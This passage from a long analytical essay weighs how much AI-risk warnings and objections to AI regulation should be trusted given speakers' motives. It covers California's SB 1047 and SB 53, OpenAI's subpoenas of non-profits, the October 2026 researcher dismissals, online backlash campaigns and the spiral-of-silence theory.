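Alexander's arguments make deliberate marketing unlikely, but a sincere warning can still be weak evidence. Its strength depends on whether the speaker would give the same warning if the danger weren't real, and an honest person who is mistaken would. Karpf raises this kind of objection. He accepts that the insiders mean what they say, but claims that people in AI safety have talked one another into believing it.

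If he is right, their number matters much less than it seems to. In the table, the disinterested speaker's warning raises the probability from 10% to 53%. A second speaker who is equally reliable and reached the same view independently would raise it to 92%, since the odds go from 10:9 to 100:9. Speakers who only repeat the first should leave it at 53%, however many there are.

Some insiders agree that the AI safety community isn't very independent. Akash, in *Akash's Shortform*, observes that many people who enter the field hope to work at a lab and expect to lose that chance if they criticise the labs. The labs and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also provide much of the field's money. But those pressures would lead people to soften their criticism of the companies, and they give nobody much reason to exaggerate the chance of extinction.

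Shared beliefs among the speakers are a bigger worry than shared funding. The examples of Hinton and Bengio partly address this worry, since both were eminent before they joined the campaign and Bengio had spent years playing down the danger. The surveys of researchers also partly address it, provided that the worried researchers weren't the only ones who replied.

Only about 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. If people who fear AI are more willing to answer questions about it, the results exaggerate how common that fear is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how large this effect can be. Before a talk at a Harvard event on AI existential risk, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in the 2023 survey. The audience was not a random sample, because its members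 chose to attend, though some of the difference may also come from the wording of the questions or from two more years of AI progress.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that the survey's invitation described its subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit when the questions turned to extinction. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

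In the worst case, every researcher who didn't reply thought the risk was zero. With a 15% response rate, the 38–51% of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more would be about 6–8% of everyone contacted. That assumption is implausible, but even then the worried researchers would far outnumber the staff who write the companies' press releases.

A more serious problem is that the researchers' estimates are unreliable. The 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but didn't give the same odds of machines being able to take over every *occupation* until 2116. Those dates are 69 years apart, even though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns about framing effects of this kind, and adds that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic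 about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues also say that experts in AI research aren't necessarily experts in forecasting. The surveys are good evidence that worry is common among people who don't work for the big companies, but they can't establish whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

Other surveys suggest the worry extends to the pace of development. Tech Brew (2025) reported one in which four in ten researchers said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted to push ahead. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported another in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The questions were different, so the two results don't establish a trend.

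### Beliefs that happen to pay

A startup founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, but that the labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year". The two concerns can be compatible. Alexander has defended what he calls "plan C", in which the more safety-minded companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safe, and release it at the last possible moment before less careful rivals catch up. Anyone who sincerely accepts this plan can have both moral and financial reasons to build powerful AI quickly.

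In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) finds that very uncomfortable. Alexander has long been one of his heroes, but he thinks plan C amounts to the same thing as openly domineering plans for one side to win the AI race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". Buterin says that when people think they may be about to destroy the world and keep building at full speed, a natural reaction is to ask whether they are a death cult.

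The founders of AI companies can hold beliefs that suit their financial interests without having changed those beliefs for money. Among the people who feared AI in 2013, some decided that nobody should build it and others decided that they had better build it first. Only the second group could end up running AI companies, and investors then funded the founders whose beliefs were good for investors.

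So the motive is a much stronger reason to doubt these people's claim that a careful company should stay at the front of the race than their claim that AI is dangerous. Hinton and Yudkowsky, who have no AI company to run, share Amodei's belief that AI is dangerous. His claim about staying at the front is the one that serves his financial interest, and many people who share his fears reject it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a "damn good reason" not to stop. A listener should somewhat discount Amodei's word on the danger and heavily discount his word on the need for Anthropic to keep building.

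A company's actions are also evidence of its sincerity. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" on 18 September and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back its models. This was a fair test, and Anthropic's later six-week delay in training partly met it. That pause and OpenAI's after the Hugging Face attack are better evidence of sincerity than an essay because pauses cost money, though a company that wants to look responsible can afford a short one.

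Musk said that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "we should believe them". He has a point that people are more credible when they speak against their own interest, but he owns a rival lab and loses nothing by agreeing that his competitors' products are dangerous.

### Warnings that cost the speaker something

Courts have long given special treatment to statements that harm the speaker. American courts, for example, normally exclude second-hand testimony but may admit a report of such a statement when the speaker can't testify, because people rarely tell lies that hurt themselves.

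Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign away his right to criticise OpenAI is the best-known case in AI of a speaker acting against his financial interest. His willingness to lose $2 million is evidence that he was sincere, whether or not he ended up losing it, because someone who privately thought the danger was hype would have had a strong financial reason to sign.

A sacrifice like this can show that a speaker is sincere without showing that they are right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher comes to believe in the danger with probability 0.5 if it is real and 0.25 if it isn't, and that everyone who believes in it gives a warning. If warning people requires no sacrifice, suppose 40% of those who don't believe in the danger also give a warning, for attention or for their employer's sake. The chance of hearing a warning is then 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.55 if it isn't, so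 a warning raises a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to about 12%. If the sacrifice is so large that only believers give warnings, the chances are 0.5 and 0.25, and the estimate rises from 10% to about 18%. A bigger sacrifice wouldn't raise it further, because the listener is already certain that the speaker is sincere.

Speakers may also give up less than it seems. Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, and has a much larger audience than he would have had as an employee. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the project's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Campaigners need donations and attention, so they too have an interest in giving warnings. Still, someone would be unlikely to give up $2 million for the chance to run a charity unless they cared about its cause.

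The public also hears about researchers who leave in alarm, but not about those who stay because they are unworried. If AI companies employed 10,000 researchers, and one in 500 would resign publicly over safety whether or not the danger was real, newspapers would have 20 resignations to report. Coxon's resignation, which also cost him equity, should therefore persuade a listener less than the same concern would if it came from an employee whom reporters had picked at random.

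Coxon did add something outsiders couldn't have known. In the post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and that he had heard the same people express fear. If the warnings were mainly marketing, one would expect alarm in public and calm in private. Internal messages could confirm or refute his account, so accepting it needn't depend on trusting him.

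The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) risked less than Kokotajlo did by resigning. The tools they asked for would slow the whole industry, which might reduce the value of their shares but wouldn't put their own company behind its rivals. More than a thousand people signed, so no employer was likely to single anyone out. Their statement deserves more weight than a company's advertising and less than Kokotajlo's resignation.

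### "Opponents of regulation only want profit"

The same test applies to people who oppose AI rules, many of whom have had to answer the charge that they are only protecting their money. Profit is a more obvious motive here than in the theory that companies call their products deadly as marketing, because a company has a direct reason to fight a rule that costs it money.

A company's opposition to a bill is weak evidence that the bill is bad if the company would probably oppose a good one too. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a bill is bad, meaning it would do more harm than good. If an executive would oppose a bad bill with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.8, the executive's opposition should raise the listener's estimate to only about 33%. If a safety campaigner would oppose a bad bill with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.03, the campaigner's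 opposition should raise it from 30% to about 81%.

Some criticisms of AI regulation are about how to prevent human extinction, so greed is a poor explanation for them. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* presents its case partly as a dialogue, in which one character expects a new AI agency to pursue safety because politicians created it for that purpose. The other replies that he would never make the same mistake about an AI. She adds that the agency's supporters had incompatible goals, so nobody should expect it to pursue any of them consistently. In a comment on *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo says that people who want rules against extinction haven't thought much about how regulatory capture could undermine them.

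Alexander's argument about timing also applies to critics of regulation. Stigler published his theory of regulatory capture in 1971, when there was no AI industry to defend.

Political commitments, like profit, can make testimony predictable. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Reason is a libertarian magazine, so it would probably oppose a new regulator whatever the merits. Its opposition alone is therefore weak evidence, as is another warning from a lifelong pessimist. But readers can check the article's argument by looking at which companies publish less than they used to and whether smaller ones are disappearing.

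Much of the dispute about regulation is over facts of this kind, such as the cost of safety rules. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarises Scott Alexander's estimate that they would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. It objects that this holds only if a lab can keep safety work separate from its other work, because evaluators and extra procedures slow down everyone around them. A lab executive has an obvious reason to exaggerate that delay, and an advocate of regulation has a reason to play it down. The labs' schedules from before and after a safety rule took effect would be better evidence than either person's word.

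## Who can criticise regulation and still be heard

During the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047, each side regularly attributed the other's arguments to money. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes the bill's author admitting, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." The bill, its amendments and most of the arguments are public, so anyone can check how supporters answered their critics and whether the critics were heard.

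### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more computing power than any model then on the market, as well as expensive modifications of such models. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), their developers would have had to:

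- write and follow a plan to prevent catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does more than $500 million of damage
- publish the plan, with sensitive parts removed, and have outsiders audit their compliance every year
- keep the ability to shut down every copy of the model under their control.

Under the bill, the state's attorney general could sue careless developers, but only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. An earlier version allowed lawsuits before any harm, but legislators removed that power at Anthropic's request. Brookings considers the removal the most significant change to the bill.

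### Fei-Fei Li and the investor

The most influential academic critic was probably Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who created ImageNet, a database of pictures that helped start the current era of AI. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) objected that the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee. She also thought its shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", would devastate open-source AI, because programmers won't build on a model that someone else might turn off. Universities depend on open models for teaching and research. Their own models cost too little for the bill to cover, but Li pointed out that this would change if governments funded academic AI as generously as she wanted.

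Gary Marcus, a supporter of the bill who distrusts the AI companies, told Li in an open letter that the kill switch requirement didn't apply to open models once they had left the developer's control. Wiener had amended the bill in June to make that clear. Brookings found Li's claim "more ambiguous" than the other disputed ones, because one clause of the amended bill still applied the requirement to any covered model. Legislators later fixed that clause. Yoshua Bengio, another supporter, conceded in Fortune (2024) that developers of much more advanced open models would find it hard to comply. He thought they should, because nobody can recall a model after its release.

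Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, accused Li of "parroting" the talking points of a16z, the venture capital firm that led the opposition to the bill, and reported that a16z had recently backed her start-up, World Labs. Fortune's *Fei-Fei Li* lists the firm among the lead investors in a $230 million funding round for the company.

Fortune should have told readers of Li's article about the investment. But the kill-switch argument depended on the wording of a public bill, so readers could check it themselves. "Parroting" is also a stronger charge than having a conflict of interest, because it implies that Li got her opinion from her investor, although two people can raise the same objection after reading the same clause.

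Politicians still listened to Li. Fortune reported that former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress sided with her against the bill. After the veto, Governor Gavin Newsom asked Li and two other academics to lead a study of how California should regulate the most advanced models.

### Dan Hendrycks and the start-up

Critics of SB 1047 made the same kind of accusation against Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. The centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill. In July 2024 Gray Swan, an AI security company Hendrycks had co-founded, launched its first products. Gorrell (2024), in the online publication Pirate Wires, argued that the bill's audits could create a market for those products.

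Hendrycks replied that the audits would check whether a company had done what it promised, as an accountant's do, and that Gray Swan didn't plan to offer them. Gorrell thought this evasive because somebody would still have to produce the test results that auditors checked, and Gray Swan's tools could do that. On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks was giving up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, the stake was worth about $20 million.

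The connection was worth reporting, and arguably more direct than Li's, since Gray Swan sold safety tools and World Labs would have come under the bill only if it trained a very expensive model. But neither Hendrycks's stake nor his giving it up is evidence of whether outside audits make AI safer. Anyone who thinks his stake discredited the bill should also think a16z's investment discredited Li's article, and few people in the dispute applied the same standard to both.

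### Would developers have gone to jail?

An early version of the bill required developers to submit safety documents under penalty of perjury. The start-up investor Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called this claim "categorically false", because perjury requires a deliberate lie.

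Wiener was right about the law, and Brookings agreed with him. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had used more careful wording on its own website, warning that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the regulator could mean jail. That is roughly true if the misrepresentation is deliberate. The false claim also had a reasonable worry behind it. Chris Lengerich, founder of the start-up Context Fund, complained in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* that developers would have to swear to a model's dangerous capabilities before training it, when he thought nobody could know them. An honest developer might worry about how a prosecutor would later read such a forecast.

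Legislators replaced the perjury clause with an ordinary civil penalty. According to Brookings, misrepresentations of the bill contributed to changes like this one, so the people who made a false claim may have got part of what they wanted.

### Which objections got an answer

The table sorts the replies to the main objections by whether they address what the bill would do (substance) or why the critic objects (motive).

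| Objection | Reply on substance | Reply by motive |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for honest mistakes (Y Combinator) | Perjury requires a deliberate lie | Wiener called the claim a "scare tactic" |
| The kill switch would destroy open-source AI (Li) | It applied only to models under the developer's control | Li's company had money from a16z |
| Start-ups would suffer (a16z) | The bill covered only models costing over $100 million | a16z owned part of OpenAI |
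| AI safety is too young a science (Representative Zoe Lofgren) | Risks could emerge within years, and companies were not waiting either | Lofgren took donations from technology companies, and her daughter worked for Google |
| The bill ignored bias and deepfakes (Li) | Other bills dealt with deepfakes | None prominent |

Most of these objections got both kinds of reply, often from the same person. Lovely reported Lofgren's donations and also argued against her claim that regulation was premature. Wiener mostly addressed the substance. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), he told Lofgren that he respected her expertise, that parts of her letter were inaccurate, and that he had first heard of her concerns when the letter arrived. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) was also civil in its August reply to Wiener, calling his intentions "laudable" before arguing that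 the bill would fail.

Supporters of SB 1047 did not simply dismiss their critics as greedy. Wiener told Y Combinator that he was still waiting for its detailed suggestions. Lengerich has a stronger complaint. He told Bloomberg Law that he and others had talked to Wiener's office early on, felt that it wasn't taking their concerns seriously, and decided "we need to be much more public about this". If both accounts are accurate, private criticism from small developers achieved less than public criticism from large investors, which gives other small developers a reason to go public from the start.

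### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that the bill could create "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it imposed strict standards on large models even when people used them for basic tasks. The first objection supports a broader law and the second a narrower one, so they are consistent only if the law should depend on how people use a model instead of how big it is, which seems to be what Newsom wanted. Such a law would be hard to apply to a company testing a model that nobody outside has used yet.

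Newsom mentioned neither jail nor the kill switch. The false claims about the bill may still have influenced him, but an honest critic could have given the same reasons, and Li had already called the size threshold arbitrary.

A year later he signed SB 53, a successor bill also written by Wiener. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes Li and her co-authors endorsing the law's "trust but verify" approach. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report dangers. It leaves out the earlier bill's kill switch and compulsory audits.

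Some people who wanted a stronger law felt that they were now the ones being ignored. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed which employees it protects. On the other side, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" and says the laws of New York and Illinois also require it.

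California has since added two laws on auditing. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, explains that SB 813 sets up government-approved auditors whom companies may choose to hire, and AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI to register from 2029. Neither law requires companies to be audited. But on 18 September 2026, ten days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on compulsory verification, auditors inside the labs, and kill switches. He had previously vetoed several of these measures.

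In December, California legislators introduced more bills on frontier AI, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A draft bill in Congress would block state rules on model development for three years, though nobody has formally introduced it.

### Labels

People can call an opponent a "doomer", "shill" or "accelerationist" without finding out what the opponent thinks. Li opposed SB 1047, but she wrote that she was "not anti-AI governance" and offered to help Wiener write a better bill. Calling all the bill's opponents accelerationists groups her with people who want no AI law at all. Calling Wiener a doomer likewise groups him with people who mainly fear human extinction, although he told Lovely that he was far more concerned with catastrophes than with extinction.

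Calling a critic of regulation a "shill" accuses them of having sold their opinion. The critic then has to answer questions about who pays them before they can discuss the bill. The label can also put off possible allies. A legislator who might have quoted a professor's objection to an audit rule has to consider whether opponents will accuse them of relying on a shill.

The best evidence on accusations of this kind comes from Barnes and colleagues, who found that a conflict of interest lowers belief in a scientist's claim. But they tested specific accusations, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on whether a label like "doomer" makes readers ignore an argument about AI or makes the person labelled stop arguing.

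### Guilt by funding

Fortune reported that when a list of groups supporting SB 1047 circulated, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, commented "EA just doing EA things". EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its donors fund much of the research on AI safety. According to Gorrell, their main grant-maker has given around $10 million to the Center for AI Safety.

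The field has so few funders that almost everybody is linked, directly or through one other person, to a funder that somebody dislikes. Li was linked directly to a16z. Anyone who co-signed a letter with Li was then linked to a16z indirectly, and a letter can have hundreds of signatories.

A funding link also often doesn't show which position the money favours. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* points out that a16z and Y Combinator both owned stakes in OpenAI while claiming to speak for "the little guy". The two firms also claimed the bill would protect market leaders from competition. If so, it would have raised the value of their OpenAI shares, and they were opposing it against part of their own interest. If the bill would instead have cost OpenAI money, the shares gave them a reason to oppose it. Readers therefore have to work out what the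 bill would do before they can tell which motive the stakes created.

### Too interested or too ignorant

People who have worked on the most advanced models usually have a job, shares or a grant that depends on AI, while people who haven't can be accused of not knowing how the models work. Lovely quotes AI investors who thought SB 1047 showed "a fundamental misunderstanding of the technology". If people can be dismissed either for having a stake in AI or for never having worked at a lab, nobody qualifies to comment on regulation.

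The careers of the few people who study these laws full-time make this worse. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to put SB 53 into practice, discloses where its contributors went after working on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the earlier study with Li, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is at OpenAI. Two others joined Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, and another joined the California agency that receives reports of AI incidents. A hostile reader could use that list to dismiss the report as the work of the companies, the effective altruists or the regulators. But employers on all sides want the same small group of experts, so it is more sensible to check the recommendations that affect each employer most closely.

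Claims about regulation also differ in the knowledge they require. Someone can notice that a definition covers too much without ever having trained a model, and a person who has trained dozens may have no idea how a California jury would interpret "reasonable care".

### The spiral of silence

*The Spiral of Silence* (1974), by the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, describes how reluctance to speak could spread. In her account, people fear isolation, so they keep track of which opinions are gaining or losing support. Those who think their side is losing speak up less. Their side then looks smaller than it is, which persuades more of its members to keep quiet.

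The theory predicts that who stays quiet about AI regulation will depend on the setting. About two-thirds of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, so a critic of regulation might hold back at a public meeting. A supporter might do so among technology investors, or while working for an administration whose president calls the danger of AI a hoax.

Researchers have tested the spiral of silence theory many times and found a weak effect. Carroll Glynn, Andrew Hayes and James Shanahan combined 17 studies in *Perceived Support for One's Opinions and Willingness to Speak Out* (1997) and found a correlation of about 0.05 between how much support people think their opinions have and how willing they are to voice them. Jörg Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies in *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018) and found a correlation of 0.10.

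A correlation of 0.10 would result if 55% of people who felt they had support were willing to speak, against 45% of those who didn't. Suppose 100 people attend a meeting about an AI bill, with 60 in favour and 40 against, and everyone senses which side is larger. Then 33 supporters and 18 opponents speak, so support appears to be 65% rather than 60%. For this to become a spiral, the remaining opponents would have to become much more reluctant to speak as their apparent share fell from 40% to 35%, and an effect this small suggests that most wouldn't.

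The small average may hide larger effects. Matthes and colleagues found the strongest effects when people talked with family, friends and neighbours about issues that touched their own lives, and AI researchers do much of their arguing with friends and colleagues. Most studies also ask people what they would do in an imagined conversation. Noelle-Neumann herself asked whether people would discuss a subject with a stranger on a long train journey. That stranger has no power over their funding, but fear of losing a job or funding could silence someone who isn't worried about isolation at all. The theory wasn't designed to account for that fear.

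### Who has the most to lose

Large companies can survive most accusations about their motives because people already assume they lobby for profit. Such accusations can do more harm to academics, small developers and civil-liberties groups, since a reputation for independence may be the main reason anyone listens to them.

Academics also have less time. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked with Li on a proposal for evidence-based AI policy, counted 120 federal AI proposals in a year and 600 more in the states, according to Fortune. A professor who spent one working day on each would need about three years, while a trade association can hire people to do it. Martin Casado of a16z, who appeared with Song and had just helped to drive the debate, said that an investor like himself should have a voice in it but shouldn't drive it. He hoped academics would inform policymakers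 in future, though nobody had offered to pay them.

Academics are also useful to both camps, which makes it harder for them to speak for themselves. Opponents of SB 1047 cited Li and other professors as victims of the bill. Lovely then described the professors as "sympathetic" figures the industry was using to protect its interests. An academic who independently reached one of a16z's conclusions would have looked like part of its campaign.

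Civil-liberties objections got even less attention. SB 1047 would have required cloud-computing companies to collect information about some customers who trained large models. Someone with no stake in AI companies' profits might reasonably ask who could see those records. The question doesn't appear in Li's article, Wiener's letter to the investors or Newsom's veto message. That doesn't mean anyone suppressed it. The companies were arguing about liability and open models, and a group with no allies in that argument had nobody to help publicise a concern about customer records.

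Li is a poor example of an academic who stopped being heard, because she had advised President Biden, ran an institute at Stanford and could publish in Fortune. Her case is more worrying for people without those advantages, who could have learned from it that a critical article would lead reporters to look into their investors.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

People who favour regulation face similar pressure. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a non-profit with three full-time employees that was working on SB 53. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI asked for all his private communications about the bill. Calvin accused the company of using its lawsuit against Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics.

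OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and hadn't fully disclosed its funding, so the company wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas a standard way to collect evidence. He also said that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on "harmonization with other standards", according to The Decoder. Calvin disagreed with that description because OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or European agreements, which he thought could exempt OpenAI from much of the law.

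Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, so it was fair for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was funding it. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog group called the Midas Project, said he would happily have told the company that Musk wasn't funding him. OpenAI subpoenaed him for what was, in effect, a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring. A former employee who knew OpenAI might get that list would hesitate to call the group.

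NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. David Sacks accused Anthropic of fearmongering the same week. In Zeff's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025), safety groups said they saw both episodes as attempts to intimidate them.

The subpoenas clearly harmed Calvin and Johnston. Calvin described the most stressful period of his career, and Johnston said insurers had since refused to cover his group. But neither stopped criticising OpenAI. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Newsom signed SB 53. Calvin did wait until the bill was signed to go public because, he said, he didn't want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from its merits. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the subpoenas publicly, "at what is possibly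 a risk to my whole career".

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but gave no further details. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

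Korbak said managers had objected to how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He thought talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it with people at other companies. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

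Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information, and employees can break it while trying to help an outside investigator. To judge whether the punishment was fair, an outsider would need to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI had treated other people who broke it.

The researchers also feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. Employees who know that three people lost their jobs over contacts with outsiders, but not which contacts, have a reason to avoid all of them. OpenAI could reduce that effect by explaining more precisely what the three did wrong.

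### The backlash of September 2026

A campaign on X against people who warn about AI intensified after Coxon resigned. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", and others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or attacked METR. All nine lines of attack became more common immediately after Coxon's post. The White House shared a message from a Pentagon account calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

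Johnston traces much of this to accounts connected with the White House, a16z and political groups that AI investors fund. He concludes that the people who accuse safety groups of running a paid influence campaign are running one themselves. He is hardly neutral, since he received one of OpenAI's subpoenas. But he acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote warnings about AI and that some prominent participants in the backlash had no known ties to the industry.

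His data can't show how much of the backlash the industry caused. He picked accounts because they promoted the message, so their share of all criticism of AI safety is unknown. One would also expect a sudden rise in criticism after such a widely read post even without coordination. Payments, shared scripts or instructions to post would be better evidence of coordination.

One of the nine "lines of attack" is the claim that liability law can replace regulation. This is a policy argument, and many people hold it without being paid to. Listing it alongside "doomer cult" treats critics of regulation in roughly the way Johnston objects to them treating safety groups.

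The backlash doesn't seem to have silenced its main targets. Dario Amodei published his longer plan in November, and Newsom issued his order on kill switches while the attacks were under way. The backlash may have had more effect on junior researchers deciding whether to sign the next open letter.

### Campaign money

Both sides have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that wants one national AI policy instead of many state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its federal filing for the second half of that year shows about $50 million in contributions, nearly all from a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta was putting $65 million into its own groups for state elections.

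On the other side, Anthropic announced in the same month that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The former members of Congress behind the group had hoped to raise about $50 million. On these early figures, campaigns against state regulation had several times as much money as campaigns for it. But the industry was divided, since two of the leading labs or their executives were funding opposite campaigns.

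This spending could narrow debate by frightening legislators. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI law, as its first target when he ran for Congress. A super PAC linked to Public First then spent about $450,000 supporting him. A legislator elsewhere might see the attacks and decide against sponsoring an AI bill. A legislator who doubts that AI needs new rules might likewise worry about advertising paid for by Anthropic. Neither effect would appear in the filings, which record only spending.

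### How to find out who has gone quiet

There is good evidence that people on every side have faced accusations, legal costs or the loss of a job, but little evidence that anyone has stopped speaking as a result. Almost all the accounts come from people who are still speaking, such as Li, Calvin and Johnston, and people who stop rarely write about it.

A fairly cheap experiment could test whether critics of AI regulation hold back more than supporters. Researchers could invite 2,000 academics, small developers and staff of civil-liberties groups to comment on a pending AI bill, and promise a randomly chosen half that legislators would see their comments without their names. Suppose that 4% of the named group and 8% of the anonymous group criticise the bill, while the share supporting it rises only from 4% to 5%. That would suggest that critics had been holding back more than supporters. With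 1,000 people in each group, the gap between the two increases would be only just large enough to distinguish from chance, so a bigger sample would be better. Running the same test on a bill to weaken AI rules would show whether supporters of regulation hold back too.

To study the subpoenas, researchers could compare how often the seven or more non-profits testified, published and spoke to reporters before and after they were subpoenaed, and do the same for similar groups that weren't. With so few groups, they could detect only a large change. They could also anonymously survey staff at these groups and researchers at the AI labs about whether they had decided against saying something in the past year, and why. Many will have been busy or had nothing to add, so the question about reasons would need to come before any mention of lawyers, funders or employers.

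## What these ways of arguing do to democratic deliberation

Most people never argue about AI in public, but they hear the people who do, and some of them vote on the result. Theorists of deliberative democracy think a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning behind it, not only from a count of preferences. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes their ideal as a free, equal and reasoned exchange among people willing to revise their views when they hear better arguments. A speaker who meets this ideal gives reasons that others can weigh, leaves room for the people a decision affects, and accepts that they may be wrong.

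Some theorists find this too strict. Iris Marion Young argued in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) that a preference for calm, orderly argument favours people whose education taught them to talk that way, and that stories and passionate speech belong in public debate too. *Deliberative Systems* (2012), edited by John Parkinson and Jane Mansbridge, proposed judging the whole public conversation instead of each speech. On this view, a one-sided warning does no harm as long as other people can answer it and the audience hears the answer.

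### How the frames measure up

Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents has premises that others can weigh and dispute, but much of the evidence for the alarm is in company records that outsiders can't read. Bengio's wish to let the public decide fully meets theorists' standard of inclusion, though people who treat the size of the danger as an answer to every objection leave little room for other views. Amodei allowed for error when he said the search for evidence should be able to show a lack of danger. Coxon's prediction about the end of the decade can also be proved wrong, but not soon enough to help legislators.

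Lind's case for existing law meets the ideal fairly well, because anyone can ask which laws would have covered the July incidents. Calling other people's fear "panic" adds nothing to that case and treats the fear as a symptom, which few people think they need to answer.

Sacks's argument about fixed costs is easy to check, and it brings the concerns of small developers who can't afford lobbyists into the debate. But the argument can't be shown to be wrong when people treat anything a company does as proof of regulatory capture.

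Critics who call extinction risk a distraction do best on inclusion, because they talk about people who are rarely invited to hearings on superintelligence, such as those arrested after a bad facial-recognition match and the workers who label toxic material for chatbots. Narayanan also showed openness to error when he said he had been wrong about the distraction claim. People who still repeat it without evidence that any issue has lost attention are less open.

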